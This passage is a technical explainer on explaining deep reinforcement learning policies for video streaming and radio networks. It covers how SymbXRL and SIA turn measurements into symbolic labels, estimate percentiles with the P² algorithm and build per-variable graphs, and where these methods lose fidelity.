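# Knowledge-graph and rule-based explanations of deep reinforcement learning policies

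## Learned control policies and the attempt to explain them with graphs and rules

Deep reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A neural network reads measurements and picks an action, the result receives a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the score. Training produces a policy, which is a mapping from observations to actions. Engineers have trained such policies to choose video quality, schedule users on a base station's antennas and divide radio capacity between services. These policies often outperform hand-written rules, but nobody can tell from a trained network's many weights why it picked a particular action, such as lowering the video quality.

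Knowledge-graph and rule-based methods attempt to explain a policy's actions from outside the policy. Software running beside the policy logs measurements and actions, replaces the numbers with labels such as "throughput high and falling", and counts which actions go with which labels. The counts go into small graphs or if-then rules that a person can read while the controller runs. The two main systems of this type, SymbXRL (Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues, *SYMBXRL*, 2025) and its successor SIA (Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues, *SIA*, 2026), both serve mobile networks. SIA also handles controllers that receive forecasts.

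### A streaming agent

Video streaming illustrates the basic terms. A streaming service cuts a film into chunks of about four seconds and stores each chunk at several bitrates. The player picks a bitrate before downloading each chunk. If the bitrate is too high, the buffer (video downloaded but not yet played) empties and playback freezes, while a bitrate that is too low gives the viewer a worse picture than the connection could have carried. In *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017) trained a neural network called Pensieve to choose the bitrate.

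The state is everything the agent observes when it chooses an action. Pensieve's state consists of the throughput and download time of the last eight chunks, the size of the next chunk at each bitrate, the buffer level, the number of chunks remaining and the bitrate of the previous chunk. Each of these measured quantities is a variable, which network engineers call a key performance indicator (KPI). The action is the next bitrate, one of six values from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second in the test video. The policy, written π(a | s), assigns a probability to each of the six bitrates in state s.

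After each chunk the agent receives a reward:

$$r_n = q(R_n) - \mu T_n - |q(R_n) - q(R_{n-1})|$$

Here $R_n$ is the bitrate of chunk n, q converts a bitrate into perceived quality, $T_n$ is the stall time in seconds, and μ is the penalty per second of stalling. In the simplest version, q is just the bitrate in megabits per second and μ is 4.3. Suppose the last chunk came at 1.2 megabits per second. Staying at that bitrate without a stall earns 1.2, while jumping to 2.85 and stalling for half a second earns 2.85 − 2.15 − 1.65 = −0.95. But if the connection then carries the higher bitrate without further stalls, every later chunk earns 2.85, and by the third chunk the jump has earned more in total than staying. Training therefore aims to maximize the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a factor γ for every step into the future. Mao and colleagues set γ to 0.99.

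Mao and colleagues trained the agent in a simulator that simulates 100 hours of downloads in ten minutes. A second network, the critic, estimated the expected return from each state, and the algorithm raised the probability of actions that turned out better than the policy's average. After training, the critic is no longer needed, and the remaining network makes the decisions. They report that average viewing quality was 12 to 25 percent higher than with the best existing method.

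The agent influences some variables more than others. Jabbari and colleagues call a variable exogenous if it changes regardless of what the agent does, and their standard example is the bandwidth available on the link. The buffer responds directly to the chosen bitrate. Measured throughput falls between these two cases. Mao and colleagues found that players fetching smaller chunks measured lower throughput on an emulated 6-megabit link with one common transport setting switched on.

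### What an operator wants to know

Pensieve's network is small, with convolution layers of 128 filters feeding a hidden layer of 128 neurons, but it is still opaque. It outputs six probabilities, and a probability of 0.8 for 750 kilobits per second doesn't show whether the buffer, the throughput or the approaching end of the video mattered. Topin and Veloso (2019) note in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that a trained agent can act in any state but doesn't provide a plan or a set of rules.

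An operator who asks about a single decision, such as why the bitrate fell when throughput was high or which measurement was decisive, needs a local explanation. Questions about the whole policy, such as whether the agent fills the buffer before raising quality or how it recovers after a stall, call for a global explanation. Topin and Veloso argue that local explanations cannot replace global ones, because a supervisor who has seen decisions justified one at a time still cannot judge the agent's overall competence. For agents with forecasts, Jabbari and colleagues also ask whether the agent uses the forecast, how far ahead it looks, and whether it gives up reward now for more later.

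Operators have practical reasons to want explanations of learned policies. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems*, describe an operator who wants to move traffic off a link by hand. Without some idea of why the system routed it there, the operator does not know where else it can safely go. Debugging is also harder when operators cannot trace a bad decision to a faulty component. However, Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues (2025), in *On AI Verification in Open RAN*, warn that explainability alone does not guarantee reliable operation.

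### Two meanings of "knowledge graph"

The term "knowledge graph" usually means a set of typed triples, each linking one entity to another by a named relation. *The Mechanism Matters* (Syed, 2026) uses the triple (key, opens, door). A triple like this states a fact about the world that doesn't depend on who uses the door.

The knowledge graphs in SIA instead record counts of the agent's actions, with one graph for each variable. A node is a symbolic state that replaces the variable's numerical value. For example, inc(throughput, High, Dropping) means that throughput has just risen, is high relative to past measurements, and is forecast to fall. An edge between two nodes represents an action, and the system stores how often the agent took it, the resulting probability and the average reward. An edge might record that the agent chose 1,200 kilobits per second forty times while throughput went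 from high to medium. These counts describe one policy on one stretch of traffic, and they change if the agent is retrained or moved to another network. SymbXRL also uses the term "knowledge graph", but its nodes are actions and its edges are transitions from one action to the next. SIA calls that design a policy graph.

Much of the literature that pairs knowledge graphs with reinforcement learning uses the graphs to give the agent outside information that shapes what it learns. Syed, for instance, used triples about keys and doors to add inputs, forbid actions or adjust rewards during training. A graph built from counts of an agent's behaviour instead describes an existing policy.

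### Matching the actions and matching the computation

Researchers can also avoid the problem by building a policy that people can read from the start. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, calls explanations of this sort intrinsic, and those that come after training, with no change to the policy, post-hoc. An agent for text adventure games by Peng, Xing and colleagues, in *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language*, leans towards the intrinsic side. Its own picture of the game is a knowledge graph, and its attention weights pick out the facts that counted most, so that "egg is interactable" appears as the reason for taking the egg. (A neural network still does the weighing, so only part of the process is legible.)

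SymbXRL and SIA explain a policy post-hoc, as do surrogates, which are simpler models that researchers train to imitate the policy. Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers and lists 17 works that use decision trees as surrogates, nine that use graphs and two that use rules. A post-hoc explanation is separate from the policy, so somebody has to check that the two agree.

An explanation can agree with a policy in two ways. Fidelity is how often, or how closely, the actions that the explanation predicts match the policy's actions. Mechanistic faithfulness is whether the explanation corresponds to the computation inside the network. For example, the rule "if the buffer is low, choose 300 kilobits per second" could be used to explain two streaming networks, one that responds to the buffer and one that ignores it and responds to long download times, which tend to occur when the buffer is low. On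 an ordinary log of viewing sessions, the rule may have the same fidelity to both networks, but it describes the computation of only one. Someone can tell the networks apart by changing the buffer reading, keeping every other input the same, and seeing whether the action changes.

Operators also need to know what causes a policy's decisions. Meng and colleagues contrast machine-learning researchers, who study which neurons fire, with operators, who want the relationship between inputs and outputs. But their own example of an operator's question is which input features affect the decision. That is a causal question, and a log of past behaviour does not answer it when the inputs move together. The field's terminology makes this harder to see. Meng and colleagues credit decision trees with high "faithfulness" because trees can represent very complex policies, which has more to do with fidelity.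 Jabbari and colleagues use the term "causal querying" when SIA looks up the most likely action for a given label, although looking up past counts involves no intervention.

### From robots to radio networks

The approach is recent and began with robots. In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, Hayes and Shah (2017) wanted to let people working alongside a robot ask about its behaviour and get an answer in words. Their system builds the answers from predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about the state, and it works for both hand-coded controllers and deep reinforcement learning. However, Topin and Veloso point out that an operator had to specify the important variables and functions.

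Topin and Veloso automated the choice of which distinctions to draw between states. Their algorithm first groups logged states by the action that the policy takes in them. It then keeps splitting groups until no feature makes a large difference to the expected return within any group. Each group becomes a node in what they call an abstract policy graph, whose edges give the probabilities of moving between groups. A reader can follow the graph to predict the agent's behaviour several steps ahead, on the simplifying assumption that the next group depends only on the current one.

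Meng and colleagues addressed the problem in computer networking with Metis, presented at SIGCOMM in 2020. For agents that make local decisions, such as Pensieve, Metis trains a decision tree on the neural network's choices. These trees performed within 2 percent of the neural networks they imitated. For planning across a whole computer network, Metis uses hypergraphs, in which a single edge can join many nodes.

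*EXPLORA* (Fiandrino, Bonati and colleagues, 2023) explains an agent that decision trees predicted poorly. The agent serves three classes of traffic on one base station and decides for each class how much capacity to reserve and how to schedule the users. It receives measurements only after an autoencoder, a type of neural network, has compressed them. An ensemble of decision trees using the compressed inputs predicted the agent's action in only 19 to 59 percent of cases, depending on the configuration. SHAP, a standard method that scores each input by its average contribution to the output, could take hours, and it scored the compressed inputs, which mean nothing to an operator. EXPLORA therefore explains the agent through the effects of its actions, using a graph. Each node is an action and stores the distribution of measurements that followed it, and the edges show which action came next.

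Those distributions are still raw numbers, which Duttagupta and colleagues saw as an obstacle to compact explanations. SymbXRL keeps actions as nodes but replaces the numbers with logical terms such as inc(users, Q4), which means that the number of users is rising and is already in the top quarter of its observed values. SIA adds the forecast trend to the label and splits the record into one graph per variable, which limits each graph to 45 nodes. Claudio Fiandrino co-wrote EXPLORA, SymbXRL and SIA, and all three papers include tests on an agent that divides a base station's capacity between classes of traffic. They seem to be successive versions of one research programme, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent replication would be.

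### How fast is real time?

Jabbari and colleagues present SIA as a real-time interpreter. In radio networks, the bounds of "real-time" are fairly definite and come from the O-RAN Alliance, an industry body that specifies open interfaces for base stations and their controllers. According to *Understanding O-RAN* (2022), near-real-time control covers loops from 10 milliseconds to 1 second, and non-real-time control covers anything slower. The O-RAN Alliance's *dApp use cases and requirements* (2024) classifies loops below 10 milliseconds as real-time control. The experimental framework in *dApps* (2025) completes such loops in under 450 microseconds on average.

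On this scale, SIA is suited to near-real-time control. Jabbari and colleagues measured a mean of 0.65 milliseconds to label the inputs, update the graphs and compute the scores for one decision. SHAP needed 141 milliseconds, and LIME, which fits a simple model around a single decision, needed 159. All three would finish within the one-second loop that Jabbari and colleagues use as their benchmark. SIA's speed becomes decisive only as loops shorten towards 10 milliseconds, where SHAP and LIME would be too slow. Below 10 milliseconds, SIA could be too slow as well, since 0.65 milliseconds is longer than the average loop in *dApps*. Streaming allows much more time, because each choice of bitrate covers about four seconds of video.

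The acceptable delay also depends on whether a person or a program uses the explanation. A controller on a 10-millisecond loop makes a hundred decisions a second, more than any operator could read explanations for. A delay of 150 milliseconds is therefore harmless to a human reader, provided that the software keeps up with the decisions someone wants explained. But a program that uses the record to change an action must finish before the action takes effect. SIA has an optional module that replaces the agent's choice when a different action has earned clearly more reward in the past, and this check takes 0.33 milliseconds.

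## Turning measurements into symbols

SIA's labels come from a module called the Symbolizer, which processes each variable separately and takes about 0.1 milliseconds per decision. It compares the newest reading with the previous one, ranks the newest reading against the variable's past values, and, if the agent has a forecast, ranks the forecast's slope against past slopes. The output is an expression such as inc(tput, High, Dropping), where tput stands for throughput. Jabbari and colleagues call this notation first-order logic, a formal language of objects, properties and quantifiers such as "for all", but the Symbolizer assigns labels using only a few thresholds, without logical inference.

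### From two readings and a forecast to a label

To detect a change, the Symbolizer divides the difference between the two latest readings by the size of the earlier one. If the ratio exceeds a threshold θ, which is 5 percent by default, the label begins with inc or dec. Otherwise it begins with const. Jabbari and colleagues recommend a lower threshold for steady variables such as packet loss and a higher one for bursty variables such as channel measurements, although 5 percent worked for all three of their agents. In their worked example, throughput rises from 12.3 to 15.7 megabits per second, a change of 3.4/12.3, or 27.6 percent, so the label begins with inc.

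This test compares each reading only with the previous one, so it misses slow drift. A throughput that climbs 4 percent at every step is labeled const each time, even though it is 48 percent higher after ten steps. The ratio is undefined when the earlier reading is zero, as with an empty buffer, and the published algorithm has no rule for that case.

Next, the Symbolizer assigns the reading to a category. In the example, the 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles of past throughput are 7.2, 10.5, 13.8 and 18.2 megabits per second. These boundaries define five buckets, from VeryLow to VeryHigh, and the reading of 15.7 falls in High. The paper puts the reading at the 72nd percentile, but linear interpolation between the two nearest boundaries gives 60 + 20 × (15.7 − 13.8)/(18.2 − 13.8) = 68.6. The paper's figure could still be right if past readings cluster in the lower part of the bucket, and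 the category is High either way.

The trend comes from a straight line fitted to the forecast, which in the example is 14.9, 13.2, 11.8 and 9.7 for the next four steps. The least-squares slope is

$$\frac{-1.5(14.9) - 0.5(13.2) + 0.5(11.8) + 1.5(9.7)}{5} = -1.70$$

megabits per second per step. The paper prints −1.68. Including the current reading as a fifth point would give −1.51, so that does not explain the difference, which is in any case too small to matter here. The Symbolizer then ranks the slope against earlier slopes. A rank below the 40th percentile earns the label Dropping, one between the 40th and 60th earns Fluctuating, and anything higher earns Spiking. Jabbari and colleagues put this slope at the 23rd percentile, which completes the label inc(tput, High, Dropping).

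A fitted line discards the shape of the forecast. The forecasts 15, 5, 5, 15 and 15, 15, 15, 15 both have a slope of zero, so they get the same trend label, even though the first contains a two-step dip that could empty a player's buffer. The label "Fluctuating" can also mislead, because a flat forecast can get it.

### Percentiles without stored readings

Computing an exact percentile requires a sorted list of all past readings, which grows for as long as the controller runs. SIA and SymbXRL instead estimate percentiles with the P² algorithm, which was designed to use a small, fixed amount of memory (Jain and Chlamtac, 1985, *The P² Algorithm for Dynamic Calculation of Quantiles and Histograms*).

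To estimate a single quantile p, such as the median (p = 0.5), the algorithm keeps five markers. They sit at the minimum, the p/2 quantile, the p quantile, the (1 + p)/2 quantile and the maximum. Each marker has a height q, which is its current estimate of the value, and a position n, which counts the readings at or below that height. A new reading pushes every marker above it one position to the right. The algorithm then compares each position with the ideal one. After seven readings, for instance, the median marker should be at position 4. If one of the three inner markers is off by one or more, it moves by a single position (d = +1 or −1), and its height follows a parabola through the marker and its two neighbours:

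$$q_i \leftarrow q_i + \frac{d}{n_{i+1}-n_{i-1}}\left[(n_i-n_{i-1}+d)\frac{q_{i+1}-q_i}{n_{i+1}-n_i} + (n_{i+1}-n_i-d)\frac{q_i-q_{i-1}}{n_i-n_{i-1}}\right]$$

If the parabola would put the heights out of order, the algorithm uses a straight line.

Jain and Chlamtac illustrate this with the median of 20 readings. After six of them, the top three markers have heights of 0.74, 0.83 and 22.37 at positions 3, 4 and 6. The seventh reading, 10.15, falls below the top marker and pushes it to position 7. The fourth marker should now be at 5.5, so it moves from 4 to 5, and the formula raises its height from 0.83 to 4.47. This new height is an estimate based on the shape of the curve and doesn't equal any stored reading.

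After all 20 readings, the estimated median is 4.44, but sorting the same readings puts the median between 1.47 and 3.39. Early estimates can be far off, and so can the buckets that depend on them. However, Jain and Chlamtac found that on random samples from four standard distributions, the mean squared error was comparable to that of sorting and tended to zero as the samples grew.

Five buckets need four percentiles as boundaries. Running the algorithm once for each percentile would take 20 markers, but a histogram version in the same paper needs only six, placed at the minimum, the four boundaries and the maximum. Jain and Chlamtac advise against the algorithm where a distribution jumps close to the quantile, and the distributions of some network variables do jump. If a buffer is empty in half of all readings, its 20th and 40th percentiles are both zero, so no sensible boundary separates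 VeryLow from Low.

### SymbXRL's quartiles and averages

SymbXRL's labels are coarser than SIA's. Each label combines inc, dec or const with a quartile from Q1 to Q4 and includes no trend, so a variable has 12 possible labels, compared with 45 in SIA. For some quantities in the antenna-scheduling agent, Duttagupta and colleagues add a fifth category, MAX, for the highest value seen so far.

SymbXRL does not state how small a change counts as const. Two averages of decimal measurements rarely match exactly, yet const(tx_brate, Q4), a steady and high transmission rate, is among its most frequent labels. Either SymbXRL applies some tolerance, or const means that the variable stayed in its quartile. These readings can produce different labels, since a variable can rise by a third without leaving Q4.

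SymbXRL also averages measurements before labeling them. For the agent that divides a base station's capacity, it averages the ten latest measurements of each variable in each of the three traffic classes (slices). For the antenna scheduler, which serves seven users, it averages over the users in a group whose channels are correlated. Averaging keeps the number of labels small but removes information that the agent may use. Three users with rates of 30, 0 and 0 get the same label as three users with rates of 10 each, although the scheduler's reward includes fairness between users. Similarly, a buffer that is empty in nine measurements and holds 100 packets in the tenth has the same average as one that always holds ten.

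### Labels for actions

Both systems label actions as well as measurements. For actions with a natural order, SIA can record the change from the previous action, so dec(bitrate, 1200.0, 750.0) means that the agent lowered the bitrate from 1,200 to 750 kilobits per second. A choice between named options becomes an expression such as toPolicy(WF), which selects the waterfilling scheduler. For the antenna scheduler, SIA records the percentage of resources that each group receives. Recording each change makes the agent's steps easy to follow, but it requires more labels. Pensieve's six bitrates give 36 pairs of old and new bitrate, and a choice of 750 gets a different label depending on the previous bitrate.

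SymbXRL labels scheduling policies in the same way. For the antenna scheduler, it records the group, the quartile for the number of scheduled users, and the share of the group that is scheduled, rounded to the nearest 25 percent, so one user out of three appears as 25 percent. For the slicing agent, which distributes 50 blocks of radio capacity, it records the categories of the old and new allocations.

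The paper defines these block categories inconsistently, which affects how a reader should interpret one of its results. The table of symbols lists five categories, but the text defines ten, each covering a tenth of the range. Duttagupta and colleagues describe const(PRB, C4), where PRB stands for physical resource block, as a high allocation. Under the text's definition, C4 covers 15 to 20 blocks, roughly an equal share for one of three slices. With five equal categories, it would cover 30 to 40 blocks, which is high. The paper's total of 180 possible action labels matches neither version, since multiplying the listed factors gives 135 with five categories and 270 with ten.

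### One label for two behaviours

A bucket boundary marks a change in how common a reading is, which need not coincide with the point where the network changes its action. Suppose that, with every other input fixed, a streaming network picks 2,850 kilobits per second when throughput is below 16 megabits per second and 4,300 when it is above. In the worked example, the High bucket runs from 13.8 to 18.2, so the switch falls in the middle. If past readings are spread evenly across the bucket, each bitrate makes up half of the record for High. Throughput completely determines the action here, but a reader could easily conclude from the record that the policy is inconsistent at this level of throughput, or that some other variable makes the difference.

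More data would not fix this. A rule that predicts the action from the label alone must pick one bitrate for the whole bucket, so it will be wrong for half of the High readings, or a tenth of all readings. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, proves a general version of this result for rules that divide each variable at its quantiles. The best such rules choose the policy's most common action in each cell of the resulting grid, and they are wrong wherever the policy takes a different action within that cell. They match the policy exactly only in special cases, for example when the thresholds lie on the policy's own boundaries. Ten buckets would achieve that here, because the policy's boundary of 16 is the 70th percentile and would become a threshold.

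More buckets generally help, but the error shrinks slowly and the policy's boundary crosses more label combinations, especially when there are many variables. Garrido-Merchán analyses a policy whose boundary is slanted, as it would be if the network accepted a lower throughput when the buffer was fuller. With readings spread uniformly, the error can shrink no faster than 1/B, where B is the number of buckets per variable. The number of label combinations that the boundary crosses grows as B^(d−1), where d is the number of variables. Doubling B therefore halves the error at best, while the number of crossed combinations doubles with two variables and increases eightfold with four. Numerical tests with two, three and four variables closely matched both rates.

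A different remedy is to place the thresholds where the policy's actions change. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* and found that it matched the policy better than splitting at the median. Fuzzy membership, which lets a reading count as partly Medium and partly High, makes the boundaries between buckets gradual but does not reveal a change of action in the middle of a bucket.

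### "Dropping" and "High" are relative terms

A rising forecast can be labelled Dropping, because the label means only that the slope is below the 40th percentile of past slopes. Suppose a phone has been moving towards a base station, and the last ten forecast slopes were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and so on up to 2.0 megabits per second per step. A new forecast of 15.0, 15.3, 15.6 and 15.9 rises by 0.3 per step. Only one of the ten past slopes is lower, so the forecast is labelled Dropping. The opposite error occurs after a long decline, when a gentle fall can be labelled Spiking.

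This can happen in ordinary operation too. The 40th percentile is above zero whenever fewer than 40 percent of past slopes are zero or negative, for example when throughput tends to recover slowly and collapse quickly. An operator who sees inc(tput, High, Dropping) beside a raised bitrate might suspect that the agent ignores its forecast, even though the forecast was favourable. Printing the slope next to the label would prevent this mistake and take almost no effort.

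The value categories are also relative, and their boundaries move. Suppose the worked example uses 1,000 past readings, and the phone then connects to a faster cell where every reading exceeds 18.2. With exact percentiles, the label for 15.7 changes as follows.

| Later readings, all above 18.2 | Share of all readings below 15.7 | Category of 15.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | High |
| 500 | 46% | Medium |
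| 1,000 | 34% | Low |
| 3,000 | 17% | VeryLow |

A trained network with fixed weights responds to 15.7 in the same way each time if its other inputs are the same. However, the records for High now mix readings of 15.7 from the slow cell with much faster ones from the new cell, so "High" may refer to different conditions in the morning and in the evening.

Jabbari and colleagues present the moving boundaries as an advantage because the categories adapt to changing network conditions. Relative categories also let one Symbolizer serve agents whose variables have very different scales. But P² gives every past reading equal weight, so it adapts more slowly the longer it runs. Moving 15.7 from High to Medium takes about 144 faster readings after the first 1,000, but about 14,400 after the first 100,000, or 16 hours of video in four-second chunks.

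The estimates also become less accurate when conditions change. Arandjelović, Pham and Venkatesh (2014), in *Two Maximum Entropy Based Algorithms for Running Quantile Estimation*, point out that P² and similar methods implicitly assume a stationary stream, one whose statistical behaviour stays the same. In one of their surveillance-camera streams, the 95th percentile barely changed for about 190,000 readings, then rose more than tenfold during a burst of activity. The better of their two algorithms had less than a tenth of the error of existing methods on such streams. A better estimator would place SIA's boundaries more accurately, but the labels would still drift because the true percentiles change.

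Drift matters most for a quantity that only grows. Duttagupta and colleagues interpret the data sent to one group of users being consistently in Q4 as a sign of efficient scheduling. Jabbari and colleagues, who study a scheduler with the same kinds of input, describe the data sent per user as cumulative. If SymbXRL computed its quartiles on running totals, the latest total would almost automatically fall in a high quartile, because it is always near the top of its own history. In one of their analyses, Jabbari and colleagues avoid this problem by labeling the change in the total instead.

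### How many categories

Jabbari and colleagues report that fewer than three categories make explanations too generic, while more than seven prolong the cold start, the early period when most labels have few records. They prefer an odd number because it provides a middle category, and they chose five categories for values and three for trends. They give no measurements to support the limits of three and seven, but counting the labels makes the upper limit plausible. Each value category combines with three kinds of change and three trends to make nine labels, so nine categories would give 81 labels instead of 45. A ten-minute video contains 150 decisions, so even with five categories the average label would have about three records, and most records would fall under a few common labels.

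An odd number of categories also avoids putting a boundary at the median. With SymbXRL's four quartiles, a variable that hovers around its usual value keeps switching between Q2 and Q3, but with five categories it stays in Medium. The best number still depends on the policy and the length of the log. A policy with sharp switches needs narrow buckets, but a short log has too few data points to fill them.

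### When symbols absorb forecast errors

Forecasts are often wrong, and Jabbari and colleagues acknowledge that this affects both SIA's explanations and the module that replaces the agent's actions. They argue that symbols provide resilience, because a moderate error has no effect unless it moves a variable into a different category. This is true by construction for the labels, but the amount of protection depends on the size of the errors relative to the width of the categories.

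The forecaster chosen for the redesigned streaming agent has a mean absolute error of 20 percent, compared with 30 and 80 percent for two alternatives. In the worked example, a 20 percent error would move a forecast value of 15.7 down to 12.6, which is Medium, or up to 18.8, which is VeryHigh. For any value in the Low, Medium or High bucket, a 20 percent error in at least one direction would change the bucket. Only the two outer buckets, which are open at one end, contain values that would stay in the same bucket either way.

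Some forecast errors change a trend label more easily than others. If every forecast value is too high by the same amount, the slope doesn't change. If every value is 20 percent too high, the slope goes from −1.70 to −2.04 and the label stays Dropping. But if the first two values are 20 percent too low and the last two are 20 percent too high, the slope becomes +0.28, and the forecast shows a slight rise instead of a steep fall.

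Steady variables have narrow buckets, so a small forecasting error can put a value in the wrong one. Jabbari and colleagues acknowledge this but respond that such variables are usually easy to forecast. That is reasonable in calm conditions, but less so when a normally steady variable suddenly moves, which is when an operator is most likely to look at the explanation.

The reply works better for the module that replaces actions than for the explanations. That module looks up actions by label, so an error that leaves every label unchanged also leaves its suggestion unchanged. But a forecast-aware network receives the forecast as numbers. If it switches action at a forecast bandwidth of 16 megabits per second, an error that turns 16.5 into 15.7 changes the bitrate it chooses, even though the forecast's label is still High.

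## Building one graph per variable

After the Symbolizer labels the measurements, SIA records each decision in several graphs, one for each variable. In the throughput graph, for example, the agent's action is an edge from the throughput label at one decision to the throughput label at the next.

Suppose the agent picks 1,200 kilobits per second when throughput is High (leaving out the rest of the label). It earns a reward of 1.2, and throughput is Medium at the next decision. The throughput graph then changes as follows.

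1. If High or Medium has no node yet, the software creates one.
2. The number of visits to High rises by one, and so does the count for the edge from High to Medium under the action 1,200.
3. The action probabilities at High change, because each is the action's count divided by the number of visits. If the agent had picked 1,200 in 40 of 50 earlier visits, the probability goes from 80 percent to 41/51, or 80.4 percent.
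4. The average reward moves towards the new reward. A running average, $\bar{R} \leftarrow \bar{R} + (r - \bar{R})/n$, does this without any stored history, where r is the new reward and n counts the rewards so far, including the new one. An average of 1.10 over 40 choices becomes 1.10 + 0.10/41, or 1.102.

Every graph, including the buffer graph, receives the same action and reward under its own labels. The graph updates are independent of each other, so they can run in parallel, and the total work grows in proportion to the number of variables. Jabbari and colleagues found that the updates took an average of 0.265 milliseconds per decision on the streaming agent with the most inputs.

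Both SIA and SymbXRL also draw policy graphs, whose nodes are actions. A run of four decisions is enough to see the difference.

| Decision | Throughput | Bitrate chosen (kilobits per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Medium | 750 |
| 2 | Medium | 750 |
| 3 | High | 1,200 |
| 4 | Medium | 750 |

The throughput graph gets edges from Medium to Medium and from Medium to High when the agent chooses 750, and an edge from High to Medium when it chooses 1,200. The policy graph gets edges from 750 to 750, from 750 to 1,200 and from 1,200 to 750. An operator can use the throughput graph to look up what the agent does at High throughput. The policy graph is better for seeing how long the agent stays at a bitrate and which one it chooses next, but it contains no input measurements, so it cannot show why the bitrate changed.

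### What splitting saves

A single graph for all variables would need a node for every combination of labels. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) gives the general rule that a model conditioning actions on n attributes, each with m possible values, must store up to $m^n$ probability distributions. Five variables with 45 labels each have $45^5$ = 184,528,125 combinations, while five separate graphs have at most 5 × 45 = 225 nodes.

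Jabbari and colleagues stress that using one graph per variable saves memory. They say SIA's memory use grows with the numbers of variables, labels and actions. With five variables, 45 labels and six bitrates to choose from, SIA stores 5 × 45 × 6 = 1,350 action counts. Edges between pairs of labels need more, up to 5 × 45 × 45 × 6 = 60,750 counts, but this still takes very little memory.

In practice, however, a joint graph built from 100,000 decisions would need at most 100,000 nodes, not 185 million, because software has to store only the combinations that occur. The larger benefit of splitting is that it leaves more records for estimating each probability. Spread over 45 labels, 100,000 decisions give an average of about 2,200 records per label. In a joint graph, many combinations would probably have only one or two records, too few to estimate a probability.

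### Are SymbXRL's graphs really smaller?

Duttagupta and colleagues report a similar reduction in the size of policy graphs. For the slicing agent, they count 180 possible nodes in SymbXRL and 31,752 in EXPLORA. For the antenna scheduler, they count 75 in SymbXRL and 128 in EXPLORA.

Both EXPLORA figures follow from the printed factors. There are 1,176 ways to divide 50 blocks among three slices if each gets at least one, and 27 ways to assign one of three schedulers to each slice, so there are 1,176 × 27 = 31,752 combinations. With seven users, each either scheduled or not, there are $2^7$ = 128 actions. SymbXRL's 75 is also consistent, since it is the product of three user groups, five categories for the number of scheduled users and five percentages.

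The listed factors do not give 180. With five block categories, reaching that total would require a fourth option somewhere, perhaps for an unchanged scheduler. The formula also counts the block category only once, although each label names both a starting and a final category. Counting pairs of five categories gives at least 3 × 25 × 3 = 225 labels, but these corrections are all small compared with 31,752.

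A bigger problem is that the nodes represent different things. A node in EXPLORA is a whole action, covering the blocks and schedulers of all three slices, while a node in SymbXRL covers one slice, and SymbXRL's total is the sum of three separate lists. EXPLORA would also need far fewer nodes if it listed raw actions by slice. Each slice can receive 1 to 48 blocks under one of three schedulers, which makes 144 nodes per slice and 432 in total.

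| Agent | Whole actions, raw numbers | Split by slice or group, raw numbers | Split by slice or group, symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slicing | 31,752 | 432 | 180 |
| Antenna scheduling | 128 | at most 36 | 75 |

For the slicing agent, splitting reduces the count by a factor of 74, and symbols reduce it by a further factor of 2.4. For the antenna scheduler, symbols increase the count. If each of the three groups has at least one of the seven users, listing every possible selection within each group takes at most $2^5 + 2 + 2 = 36$ entries. A drawback of splitting is that a graph for one slice does not show which other slice gained or lost blocks at the same decision.

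These counts are of possible nodes. Fiandrino and colleagues add a node to EXPLORA's graph only when the agent takes a new action. Their experiments last 30 minutes with a step every 250 milliseconds, or 7,200 steps, so each run can produce at most 7,200 nodes.

### When two variables matter together

Jabbari and colleagues justify separate graphs by "KPI independence". The variables are not statistically independent, since a chunk's download time depends on throughput, and the same paper describes bandwidth and throughput as correlated inputs. Even if they were, separate graphs would lose information whenever the effect of one variable on the action depends on the value of another.

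For example, a controller might shift capacity between two slices, A and B, only when exactly one of them has a high buffer. If both buffers are low, no shift is needed, and if both are high, neither slice has capacity to spare. In this example, each of the four combinations of high and low buffers occurs 100 times.

| Buffer of A | Buffer of B | Decisions | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 100 | Hold |
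| High | Low | 100 | Shift |
| Low | High | 100 | Shift |
| High | High | 100 | Hold |

The two buffers together determine the action completely, but in the graph for A, the nodes High and Low each have 100 shifts and 100 holds. The graph for B has the same counts. A controller that tossed a coin at every decision would produce the same action probabilities, so no calculation on these probabilities can distinguish the two controllers, even with more data of the same kind. SIA's influence score, which measures how much the action probabilities for each variable differ from their average, would be zero for both buffers if these were the only variables.

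The graphs can be more misleading when the combinations are not equally common. Suppose B's buffer is high in only 10 percent of decisions, whatever the state of A. The graph for A then shows shifts in 90 percent of decisions at High and 10 percent of those at Low, which looks like a simple rule about A. If B's traffic grows until its buffer is high 90 percent of the time, the percentages swap in new records for A. An operator would conclude that the policy had reversed, although the network's weights had not changed.

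This example is a worst case, and milder interactions are partly visible in the separate graphs. Suppose a streaming agent lowers the bitrate whenever throughput and buffer are both low, and only then, and each is low half the time independently of the other. The throughput graph then has reductions in half of the Low records and none of the High ones, and the buffer graph shows the same pattern. The operator can see that both variables matter and that the agent lowers the bitrate only when both are low. But the graphs do not record how often both are low at once, so the operator cannot tell from them whether the agent always lowers the bitrate in that case.

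SIA's optional module for replacing actions has the same weakness. It goes through the forecast variables one at a time, finds the action with the best average reward for the current and forecast labels, and stops at the first variable for which a different action has clearly earned more. In the slicing example, suppose A's buffer is high and the forecast keeps it high. Past shifts in this situation earned 1.0 on average, because the controller made them only when B had capacity to spare. Past holds earned 0.4, because both slices were congested. When both buffers are high again, the controller correctly holds, but the module overrides it because shifting has the higher average reward for A.

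One compromise would be a graph for each pair of variables. Five variables form ten pairs, so the graphs would have at most 10 × 45² = 20,250 nodes in total. They would reveal the rule in the slicing example but could still miss rules that depend on three variables. They would also need more data, since 100,000 decisions would leave an average of about 49 records per pair of labels.

### Structures that keep combinations together

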